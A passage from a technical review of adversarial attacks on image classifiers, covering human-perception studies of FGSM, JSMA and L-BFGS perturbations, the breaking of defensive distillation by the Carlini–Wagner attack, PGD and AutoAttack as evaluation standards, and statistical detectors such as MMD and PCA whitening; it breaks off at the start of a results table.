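The FGSM paper gives less evidence. Its claim about photographs rests on one picture, the panda, whose caption calls the perturbation "imperceptibly small". One picture is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the change is the smallest the file format can store. For the MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues only state in the footnote that people read them "without difficulty", and they don't describe an experiment that supports this.

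### The Mechanical Turk study

Papernot and colleagues did test people. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online service where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them original and altered MNIST digits. For each image, they asked whether it was a digit and, if so, which one. The study had three parts:

- A baseline, in which 74 participants saw 222 unaltered digits. They recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly.
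- A test of how many pixels the attack may change, in which 184 participants saw 1,707 images with θ = 1, so that every altered pixel turned white. When at most 14.29% of the pixels had changed, participants recognised 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that level, they named 71% correctly.
- A test of how far each pixel may move, in which 203 participants saw 5,355 images. They recognised 96% as digits and named 95% correctly. With θ at −1 or +1, the share they named correctly fell to 90.5% and 90%. Between −0.7 and +0.7, they did about as well as on the originals.

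Papernot and colleagues report 349 participants in total, but the three groups add up to 461. Some people may have taken part more than once, which would also explain the number of images. Each participant was supposed to see three. At that rate, 74 participants would see 222 images, which matches the reported count, but 184 would see only 552, fewer than either of the other counts, 1,707 and 5,355. Both of those are multiples of three, as they would be if participants repeated a three-image task. If they did, the answers in the later parts are less independent than one would assume from their number, because one careless person could have given many of them.

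JSMA's changes roughly doubled the share of digits people misread, from 4.7% to 10%, though Papernot and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because the margin of error on the 222 baseline answers is only about three percentage points either way. However, the 90% accuracy is an average over images with up to 112 changed pixels, and a successful attack changed 32 on average. People may well score above 90% on typical JSMA images.

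Papernot and colleagues conclude from these results that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", but the study can't support this. Participants saw each image by itself and had to name the digit. They were not asked whether the image looked altered, so someone who noticed thirty white specks and still read a 3 would have counted as a success. Papernot and colleagues also remark that the darkening version of the attack seems harder for the human eye to detect, which makes sense only if the eye can detect the brightening version. The study is good evidence that people still read the original digit after the attack, and it is the only measurement of people in the three original papers.

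### Do changes of equal size look equally strong?

Later studies examined whether any of the usual measures of a change's size matches what people see. As early as 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the L∞ limit "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because the number of pixels changed also affects how strong a change looks to a person.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, consider separately whether a change must have a small Lp size for two images to look alike, and whether a small size is enough. Slightly rotated and shifted pictures show that the size need not be small. Two such 32 by 32 pixel pictures, of a dog and a horse, still look much like their originals, though at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each have changed and the L2 size of each change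 is at least 15.83. FGSM at 8 grey levels would produce a change with an L2 size of only 1.74 on a picture with the same dimensions.

To find out whether a small size is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total, one study for each of L0, L2 and L∞. Each participant labelled 25 images from a single group:

- unaltered images;
- adversarial images made only to fool a network;
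- images equally close to the originals, but designed to mislead people as well.

Sharif and colleagues used MNIST digits and JSMA for their L0 study. When they chose pixels to mislead people, changing about 4% of the image's pixels cut people's correct answers to 3%. JSMA changes the same share on average (4.02%), so that figure alone does not show that people would still recognize the original digit. They usually can because JSMA picks pixels for their effect on the network, and these are seldom the pixels that would draw a different digit. Sharif and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that published adversarial examples are visible. It shows only that the size limits permit changes people would notice.

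If two groups of people give an image and its altered version different labels, the two certainly look different. Sharif and colleagues also infer that the images are "likely similar" if the labels match, but this inference fails in the Mechanical Turk study.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports an experiment on when people notice changes to an image. Participants saw one of three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just notice it. They could go back to the original at any time. The researchers tested ten kinds of change on each photograph, including FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit. Four extra trials contained an obvious jump in noise, to identify people who clicked without looking. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed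 this check, and only their results were used.

The design can reject every norm of this family at once. If a change moves s values by the same amount a, its L-p size is

(s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

Two changes with the same s and a therefore have the same size, whatever p is. If any of these norms matched perception, people would notice both changes at the same a. In the cat image, the researchers changed 288 red values, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 grey levels and the changes around the eyes at 37. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments.

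The shape of the change also affected how easily people noticed it. On the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 grey levels. When the change covered the whole photograph, the median rose to 9.5, even though far more pixels changed. The researchers suspect that the edge of the square made it easier to notice against the black and white of the panda.

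The L1 size of a perturbation, the total of all its absolute changes, is a poor guide to whether people notice it. Participants noticed 96 altered pixels scattered over the panda at a median L1 size of 8,928, but noticed FGSM only at 1,068,581, about 120 times as much. The researchers also tried structural similarity, how far brightness has to move from one image's histogram to the other's, and distances between a network's internal features, but none of these fitted what participants noticed. The L3 norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the absolute changes, came closest but still left a wide spread.

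A smaller experiment gives a similar result for rankings. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty students and researchers picked the five images closest to a source image from up to twenty candidates. They largely agreed with one another, but on average their picks differed by more than one image from the five closest under the L1 norm.

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues showed 18 people original and attacked images side by side in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They made the 360 attacked images by applying six attacks, including FGSM, to twelve ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Viewers rated every image from 5, for an imperceptible change, to 1, for a very annoying one. The researchers then calculated how well 18 measures of the size of the change or the similarity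 between the images predicted the average ratings, with a correlation of 1 being perfect.

| Measure | Correlation after curve fitting | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |

They conclude that the L-p norms are unsuitable and recommend measures from research on image quality, such as SSIM and MAD. The results support this for L∞, the measure that FGSM keeps small, but not for L2. L2 has a higher rank correlation than every other measure in the study except MAD, which scores higher, and PSNR, which ties with it. They tie because PSNR is calculated from the mean squared change, which always puts images of equal size in the same order as the L2 norm. The gap between 0.914 and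 0.962 therefore comes from how well a particular curve fitted the two scales, and PSNR contains no more information about what people see than L2 does.

L2's good result here doesn't contradict its failure on the panda, the macaw and the cat. Fezza and colleagues chose strengths that ran from invisible to very annoying, and over such a range nearly any measure that grows with the strength of an attack will correlate with ratings. Their six attacks also produce fairly similar, noise-like changes. The earlier experiment compared scattered dots, solid squares and noise near the point where people first notice them, which is where an attacker would want a measure to work. So L2 can separate faint noise from heavy noise on images of one size, but it can't be used to tell whether a given change is visible.

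Even when a change is large, people can struggle to tell which image is real. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested two attacks that set no limit on the L-p size of the change, one altering colours and the other textures. Workers saw an original and an attacked photograph together for three seconds, then chose the one that looked real. They picked the attacked image 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for the other, where 50% would mean guessing. At least ten people judged each of the 600 pairs per attack, so workers were probably slightly better than chance at spotting the fake. The task measures realism, and a viewer may see at once that two photographs differ in colour without knowing which is real.

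### Why the same change shows on a sky and not on grass

Much of the mismatch comes from contrast masking, which makes a pattern harder to see on top of another pattern than on a plain surface. Suppose FGSM changes every pixel by 4 grey levels. Where two neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, the difference between them changes by 8. In clear sky, neighbours may differ by a single level, so the attack creates grain where there was none. In grass, neighbouring pixels may already differ by 50, and a difference of 58 or 42 still looks like grass.

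Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a photograph of an office. They altered ten pixels by the same amount in two places, so the two changes are equal by any L-p norm. The change is hard to find on a cluttered desk but easy to see on a plain black bag on the floor.

They turned the effect into a measure of distance. For each pixel, they take the standard deviation (SD) of the values in a small square around it, such as the pixel and its eight neighbours. The distance is then

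D = the sum of δᵢ / SDᵢ over all pixels

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. If the standard deviation is 1 in the sky and 25 in the grass, a change of 4 adds 4 to the distance in the sky and 0.16 in the grass. Their attack prefers pixels where a unit of this distance gains the most for the target label.

The formula needs some repair before anyone can use it. As printed, it adds up changes with their signs, so a rise and a fall can cancel out. It also divides by zero wherever a pixel and its neighbours are identical, as in most of the background of an MNIST digit. The second problem follows from the theory, though, because a perfectly flat background can't hide a change. FGSM lifts many of those black pixels by 64 grey levels, and JSMA turns some of them white. Photographs have texture that can hide a change, and the changes made to them were much smaller. Both differences support calling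 the changes imperceptible in the photographs but not in the digits.

Luo and colleagues compared their images with those from L-BFGS, JSMA and a repeated version of FGSM, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They judged the changes in their own images to be the least visible and JSMA's the most visible. The comparison consists of eight groups of example images, which only the researchers assessed. Szegedy and colleagues gave the same kind of evidence for the opposite claim, that the L-BFGS changes are hard to see.

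How visible a change is also depends on its colour. In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) started from pure blue and changed one of its three colour values by 0.2, or 51 grey levels. They measured the difference in CIELAB, a colour system built so that equal distances look about equally large to people. The distance was 3, 17 or 77 depending on which value they changed, although the L0, L2 and L∞ sizes were the same each time. FGSM changes red, green and blue by equal amounts everywhere, so on a background like this some of its changes will be about 25 times as conspicuous as others. Bassett and colleagues propose measuring the attack's steps in CIELAB instead, and shrinking them wherever an edge detector finds a smooth surface.

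### Where viewers start to notice, and how ε grew

The experiment with the panda tested FGSM on the photograph used in the best-known adversarial image. Participants noticed the change at a median L1 size of 1,068,581, spread over 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, or about 4 grey levels per value. The 2014 image changed each value by about one. Half the participants therefore saw nothing until the change was about four times as large, even though they could flip back to the original, which makes differences much easier to spot than in a still picture. This supports the 2014 caption, "imperceptibly small", although the researchers computed their FGSM pattern for a different network and don't report the most sensitive participant's threshold.

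FGSM's pattern is easier to see than a smooth change of the same size. When the researchers instead pulled every value of the panda towards mid-grey, which also moves all values equally but leaves the picture smooth, the median detection threshold was 9.5 grey levels. PGD was even easier to notice on the macaw, with a median threshold of 1,049 in L2 distance on the 0-to-255 scale, or an RMS distortion of 2.0 grey levels. The L-BFGS examples for AlexNet had an average RMS distortion of 1.7, and some of the 64 must have needed more. The comparison is loose because the attacks and photographs differ, but it suggests that the L-BFGS changes to photographs were nearer the edge of visibility than the FGSM change to the panda was.

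Since then, the ε in common use has grown. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked ImageNet networks with ε values up to 128 grey levels, and their experiments with printed photographs included an ε of 16. By 2019, Qin, Martens and colleagues were using an ε of 8 on CIFAR-10. In 2022, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* again used a photograph of a giant panda, with a 40-step PGD attack at an ε of 8/255.

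People noticed the FGSM pattern on the panda at a median of 4 grey levels, so a single step of 8 is twice the median and a step of 16 is four times it. PGD with the same limit can be fainter, because it does not have to change every pixel value by the full amount. CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller than the photographs in the experiment, and the visibility of a change will depend on how much the viewer enlarges them. The evidence that supports calling a change of one grey level "imperceptible" does not extend to eight. Limits of 8 or 16 are not a bad choice for testing a classifier, though, as long as people would still give the image its original label.

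## How the three became standard tests, and what replaced them

Anyone who proposed a defence in 2015 or 2016 had few attacks to test it against. The earliest were L-BFGS, which kept the L2 size of the change small, FGSM, which kept the L∞ size small, and JSMA, which kept the L0 size small. Carlini and Wagner observe that most work up to 2016 had adopted one of these measures, which is partly why they built an attack for each. A defence that withstood all three earlier attacks seemed able to handle faint, uniform and sparse changes.

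Each attack also had a known drawback. L-BFGS made small changes but was slow, FGSM was fast but made larger changes than necessary, and JSMA changed few pixels but was too slow for photographs. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) points to another drawback of JSMA, the size of the full Jacobian, which has 268 million entries for a 299×299 colour photograph and 1,000 classes. That overstates the problem for the original attack, which needs only two backward passes to compute everything it uses.

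### Public code

CleverHans, a Python library for testing models against adversarial examples, made two of the attacks easy to run. Version 1.0.0, from 2016, included one tutorial on attacking an MNIST network with FGSM and another on doing so with JSMA. Two of the library's three maintainers, Goodfellow and Papernot, had helped invent those attacks. Shared code also made scores easier to compare, because a good score against a private implementation can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was badly written.

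The guide to version 1.0.0 includes an example sentence for reporting results, which gives a test accuracy of 71.3% under FGSM with ε = 0.3. A researcher could follow this example exactly and report results for only one attack, which takes a single step.

By version 4.0.0, the CleverHans tutorials had dropped JSMA and covered FGSM and PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The model sentence remained, with the same ε and the same 71.3%. L-BFGS had no tutorial in either version, but an older version of Foolbox, another public library, lists it and JSMA alongside DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

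*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows how defences were tested in these years. It proposes penalising large input gradients during training, and tests this defence against FGSM, a targeted version of FGSM, and JSMA. It also describes the attacks in the usual way, calling FGSM images with a small ε "indistinguishable from normal examples to a human" and saying that JSMA's changes "can be hard for humans to detect". In 2022, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* still ranked JSMA among the most widely recognised and used attacks.

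### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to pass these tests and then fail was defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed after JSMA. It trains two networks of the same design:

1. Train the first network with every logit divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Run that network on the training images and keep its probabilities as new labels. A handwritten 7 might get the label "80% seven, 20% one".
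3. Train the second network on these labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

Carlini and Wagner report that, in the original tests, the success rate of attacks on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Most of this protection came from the way computers store small numbers. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when T goes back to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If an ordinary network gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, the third class has a probability of 0.09. Multiplying those logits by 100 lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Its derivative also rounds to zero, so an attack that relies on the derivative has no direction to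 follow.

Defensive distillation stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and, at first, FGSM. Small changes to an input could still make the network misclassify it, and L-BFGS could find them again once Carlini and Wagner computed its loss from the logits. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax would also have made L-BFGS work again.

Papernot and colleagues first ran JSMA on logits, but they switched to probabilities when they tested their distillation defence, as they confirmed to Carlini and Wagner. Distillation was bound to disable the version that used probabilities, so the attack failed.

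The logit version also fails on distilled networks, but the explanation for this is weaker. Carlini and Wagner argue that JSMA gives too much weight to classes with no chance of being predicted, and that larger logits magnify this fault. But multiplying every logit by the same number can't change which pair of pixels ranks first, since α and β grow by the same factor and keep their signs. The distilled network must differ in some other way. Distillation also still resisted FGSM after the logits were back to normal size, and Carlini and Wagner write that they can't explain why.

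In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence by shrinking the inputs to the softmax in a standard attack and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. JSMA's figures for an undefended network had been almost the same, 97.1% and 4.02%.

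### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's second response was a new set of attacks. The L2 version is a direct successor to L-BFGS. It also balances the size of the change r against a loss, but computes the loss from the logits:

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c·f(x + r), where f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ, −κ)

Zₜ is the target's logit, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 5, the loss is 2. With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero when the two logits are equal, and beyond that point the attack minimizes only the distance. With a larger κ, the attack continues to reduce the loss until the target's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ.

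The attack uses binary search to find the smallest value of c that succeeds. In tests on MNIST, this value gave a change within 5% of the best one 70% of the time. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w, which can take any value. This removes the need for an optimiser with built-in limits, such as L-BFGS-B, and Carlini and Wagner used a newer optimiser, Adam.

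Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions by running 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, which takes 200,000 gradient computations, while FGSM needs only one. They reported that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

The table shows average L∞ sizes on a 0-to-1 scale for randomly chosen target labels, with success rates in brackets. The FGSM results use the smallest ε found to work on each image, and an image counts as a failure only if no ε worked. The averages leave out failures.

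| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Repeated gradient sign | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

Most of the improvement over FGSM comes from repeating the step. According to the abstract, the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones, but for the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the repeated gradient sign attack needed a perturbation of about 0.008, while the new attack needed 0.0092.

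FGSM does much better when any wrong label counts as success. By that standard, all three attacks succeeded on every ImageNet image, with an average distortion of 0.004, or one grey level. Kurakin and colleagues had much less success with FGSM on photographs, but they fixed ε in advance and tried one direction per image. Carlini and Wagner let ε vary and apparently kept the easiest of 100 target labels, so FGSM could use up to 100 directions per image and any step size along each.

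The gains in L2 size are larger. The tables don't include L-BFGS, but they do include DeepFool, which had already beaten it.

| Attack, easiest target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For a random target on MNIST, the new attack changed images by an average distance of 1.76. In the comparison of loss functions, the same objective scored 3.47 and cross-entropy scored 4.35. Those two scores may be squared distances, since 1.76 squared is 3.1 and the scores for the easiest and hardest targets are also close to the squares of the new attack's distances. If so, cross-entropy made changes about 12% larger than the other objective did, rather than 25%.

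All three Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded every time against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average L2 size of the perturbation for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". That slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the size rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 is still an RMS distortion of under three grey levels.

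They also proposed a test that needs no access to the defended network, in which images are made with a large κ on an ordinary network and then shown to the defended one. Distillation failed this test too. They suggested that designers at least try the new attacks before trusting a defence, and in 2017 they used the attacks against detectors.

### PGD and AutoAttack

PGD became the usual replacement for FGSM. It starts from a random point within ε of the original image, then repeatedly takes a small step along the signs of the gradient and moves any pixel that has gone beyond ε back to the limit. According to Sheatsley and colleagues, it differs from the repeated FGSM that Kurakin and colleagues had described only in its random start. The attacker chooses the number of steps, T, and their size. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses steps of 2.5ε/T. With ε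 at 8 grey levels and ten steps, each step is 2 levels, so a pixel can move 20 levels in total, enough to cross its whole 16-level range.

A badly chosen step size can make PGD fail, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a suite of attacks with almost no settings for the user to choose. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other the difference of logits ratio loss. The third, FAB, searches for a nearby boundary, like DeepFool. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it.

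The ratio loss deals with the very weakness that distillation exploited. For an image with the correct label y, it is

−(Z_y − the highest logit of any other class) / (the highest logit − the third highest)

With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, this loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. It is still −0.5 with logits of 500, 300 and 100, so scaling up a network's logits doesn't weaken the loss.

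### How a weak attack inflates a score

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable on a given image, but a network that resists one attack may still be fooled by another. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack, and it can be far too high if the attack used is weak.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and 800 of those have an adversarial version within the permitted distance. Its true accuracy under attack is 10%, but if FGSM finds adversarial versions of only 300 of the 800, its measured accuracy will be 60%. Suppose a second network has a true accuracy under attack of 45%, and FGSM finds nearly all of its adversarial versions, so its measured accuracy is 50%. A comparison using only FGSM will rank the first network's defence higher, although it is the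 weaker of the two.

Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network had such a gap between its scores against single-step and multi-step attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients without removing the vulnerability. It also notes that many models' scores fell considerably when Croce and Hein re-tested them with AutoAttack.

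The choice of ε can mislead in the same way. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that an attack may do well at one ε and badly at another, and recommends plotting accuracy over a range of ε values. It also criticizes researchers for comparing attacks on different models, with faulty implementations and unequal amounts of computation. Such comparisons make it hard to know which attack is strong enough to trust.

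### How researchers use the three attacks now

FGSM is still in common use, usually alongside a stronger attack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports accuracy under FGSM and PGD at every ε from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and up to 17 grey levels in steps of half a level on CIFAR-10. It also reports the average L2 size of the changes made by the Carlini–Wagner attack, the kind of figure reported for L-BFGS in 2013. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a comparison designed for students to reproduce, runs both FGSM and PGD because its design rules out relying on a single attack. FGSM suits teaching because its whole calculation fits in one line.

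*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) tests image classifiers with FGSM, PGD and random Gaussian noise. It calls FGSM "powerful", which was a fair description in 2014 but no longer is. The noise adds little to the test, as the 2013 experiments had already shown.

JSMA is also used outside images. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) uses it against systems that look for intruders in network traffic, along with FGSM, PGD and HopSkipJump, which relies only on the model's decisions. Papernot and colleagues had expected JSMA to suit inputs of this kind. Its search over pairs of features is practical there because a traffic record with 80 features, for example, has only 3,160 pairs. None of these four studies lists L-BFGS among its attacks.

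Some recent work relies more heavily on FGSM. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes it the main gradient-based test in a task where AI agents audit medical classifiers, and calls it the most widely used evaluation method in the literature. The task's "hardened" classifiers were trained on FGSM images, so one would expect them to score well against FGSM even if PGD could still fool them. The paper accepts that resistance to FGSM is only a partial measure, and its score includes other components.

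*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) compares FGSM with a new attack that changes pixels according to their estimated contribution to the network's decision. The new attack had a misclassification rate of 73%, compared with 52% for FGSM, but a one-step attack from 2014 is easy to beat. The comparison also treats FGSM at ε = 0.2 as imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a change of 51 grey levels, whereas half the viewers of the panda photograph noticed FGSM at about 4.

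Current guidance gives FGSM a small role at most. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, as summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, recommends that researchers adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds, and check that each has converged. FGSM alone meets none of these conditions. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) proposes a measure that needs no attack, and compares it with model rankings based on PGD and AutoAttack, but not FGSM.

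AutoAttack doesn't satisfy the whole checklist either, because it runs the same four attacks on every defence and so can't adapt to any of them. Sheatsley and colleagues object more generally to the field's reliance on a few fixed attacks. They recombined the components of known attacks into 576 attacks and ran these on seven datasets. The best attack depended heavily on the data, the measure of perturbation size and whether the network had been trained on adversarial examples.

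FGSM remains useful as a quick check. If it breaks a defence, no further test is necessary. If PGD with the same ε fools a network less often than FGSM does, either PGD is badly set up or the network's gradients are misleading, and the researcher should find out which before reporting a score.

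## Traces in the pixels: detecting the attacks from image statistics

Papernot and colleagues reported one of the first measurable traces of an attack in the JSMA paper itself. They noticed that the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was "always higher" for their adversarial digits than for clean ones. They give no figures, and they warn that the method may not work reliably in other settings. Most later detectors in this section use some version of this simple calculation.

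### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Suppose JSMA raises one pixel from 0 to 1 in the black background of a digit. Its four neighbours are all at 0, so four differences go from 0 to 1 and the sum of squares rises by 4. A successful attack changes 32 pixels on average, and if they were all isolated, the sum would rise by 128.

In an image with only black and white pixels, the sum equals the length of the border between ink and background, counted in pixel sides. A vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide has a sum of 44. Adding 32 isolated single-pixel specks would raise it to 172, almost four times as much.

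The sum can rise, fall or stay the same. When a black pixel with b black neighbours out of four turns white, the sum changes by 2b − 4. A pixel with no white neighbours adds 4, one with two adds nothing, and one that fills a hole in a stroke subtracts 4. But most of a digit image is background, and JSMA chooses pixels for their effect on the class scores, regardless of whether they extend a stroke, so its changes will probably raise the sum overall.

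FGSM usually changes both pixels in a pair. Let d be the original difference between two neighbours, and let s₁ and s₂ be the signs, +1 or −1, that the attack gives them. The new difference is d + ε(s₁ − s₂). If the signs are independent and equally likely, s₁ − s₂ is 0 half the time, and +2 or −2 a quarter of the time each. Its average is 0 and its average square is 2, so the expected squared difference becomes

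d² + 2ε²

At an ε of 8 grey levels, the second term is 128. In a smooth patch of sky where neighbouring pixels differ by 1, the expected squared difference rises from 1 to 129. In grass where they differ by 50, it rises by only 5%, from 2,500 to 2,628.

A defender does not have the original to compare with the image it receives. The clean grass has a much higher sum than the attacked sky, so no single threshold on the sum can separate clean photographs from attacked ones. A useful detector has to estimate what each image's sum would have been without an attack.

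The formula also assumes that neighbouring signs are uncorrelated. A convolutional network applies each filter to several adjacent pixels, so their gradients may well be correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the two signs, the added term is 2ε²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the increase for ε = 8 grey levels is 64 instead of 128, and if neighbouring pixels always changed in the same direction, it would be zero. The signs may also depend on the picture, and an attack that tended to darken the brighter pixel of each pair and brighten the darker one would smooth the image.

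Clipping complicates the calculation for digits. At ε = 0.25, a black pixel either stays at 0 or rises to 0.25, so the expected squared difference between two black neighbours rises from 0 to 0.03. At a sharp black-white edge, clipping means the two pixel values can only stay the same or move closer together, so the expected squared difference falls from 1 to 0.59. FGSM could therefore barely raise the sum of squared differences for a digit with many sharp edges, even though its changes are easy to see.

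### Comparing batches of images

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues replaced this single statistic with a general test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. The group included Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped invent JSMA. The group argues that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. Even if this is right, only experiments can show how many images a defender needs to detect the difference.

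Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its general form, MMD is the largest gap that any function from a chosen family can produce between its average over one set and its average over the other. The version used here compares images through a Gaussian kernel, which gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Identical images score 1, and the bandwidth σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The test then has these steps:

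1. Take a set of clean images and a set of suspect images.
2. Compute the average similarity within the clean set, within the suspect set, and between the two sets.
3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. This gives the squared MMD.
4. Pool the images, draw two new sets from the pool at random, and compute the MMD again. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Find the share of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.
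6. If it is below 0.05, conclude that the two sets come from different distributions.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 within the clean set, 0.46 within the suspect set and 0.40 between them. The squared MMD is 0.50 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.16. If both sets came from one distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

Grosse and colleagues ran the test 200 times at each batch size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs rejected the batch. On MNIST, confident detection required 50 FGSM images at ε = 0.275 or 100 JSMA images with an average of 16 changed pixels. An attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit went undetected even in batches of 500. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected with a threshold of 0.05.

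They also measured the MMD between the training digits and several kinds of altered digit, using sets of 1,000:

| Digits compared with the training set | MMD |
|---|---|
| Clean test digits | 0.105 |
| JSMA | 0.14 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirrored | 0.306 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Blurred | 1.021 |

Mirrored digits are further from the training set than JSMA digits or weak FGSM digits are, and blurred digits are further still. The test can therefore show that a batch is unusual, but not that someone attacked it. A scanner slightly out of focus might set off the same alarm. (The paper's text claims that blurring mainly affects a second measure, the energy distance, but its own figures show the reverse.)

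To reduce the number of images needed, Grosse and colleagues also ran the test separately for each digit class. When they grouped the altered digits by their original class, the test needed only 50 images to detect JSMA. But a defender doesn't know the original class, and with the digits grouped by the label the network predicted, the test still needed 100 images.

The larger limitation is that the test works only on batches. It can't identify which images in a rejected batch are adversarial, and clean images in the batch make the adversarial ones harder to detect. If only a tenth of the images are adversarial, the true MMD is a tenth of what it would be for a fully adversarial batch. Grosse and colleagues tried similar tests on single images, but many of them did not work with so many pixel values. To detect individual adversarial images, they trained the classifier itself to recognise them.

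### Directions in which clean images hardly vary

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, had already proposed a detector that works on one image at a time. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies and orders them from most variation to almost none.

In most photographs, two neighbouring pixels have similar values, so their shared brightness varies a lot and their difference varies little. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 grey levels along the shared-brightness direction and 2 along the difference direction. FGSM with an ε of 10 moves the pair by about 14 levels, along the first direction if the two pixels change with the same sign and along the second if the signs differ. That is 0.28 standard deviations in shared brightness, which is unremarkable, but 7 in the difference, which would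 almost never happen in a clean image.

For a whole image, the detector works as follows:

1. Subtract the average training image and compute the covariance matrix of the training set, which records how pixel values vary together.
2. Find the principal components and order them by variance.
3. Express the new image as one coefficient per component, and divide each coefficient by that component's standard deviation. This step is called whitening.
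4. Keep only the last coefficients, from the 700th of 784 on MNIST and from the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10.
5. Compute the variance of these coefficients, and flag the image if it is too high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested FGSM with a step of 10 grey levels and a repeated attack with steps of 1. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs.

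| Images | FGSM | Repeated attack |
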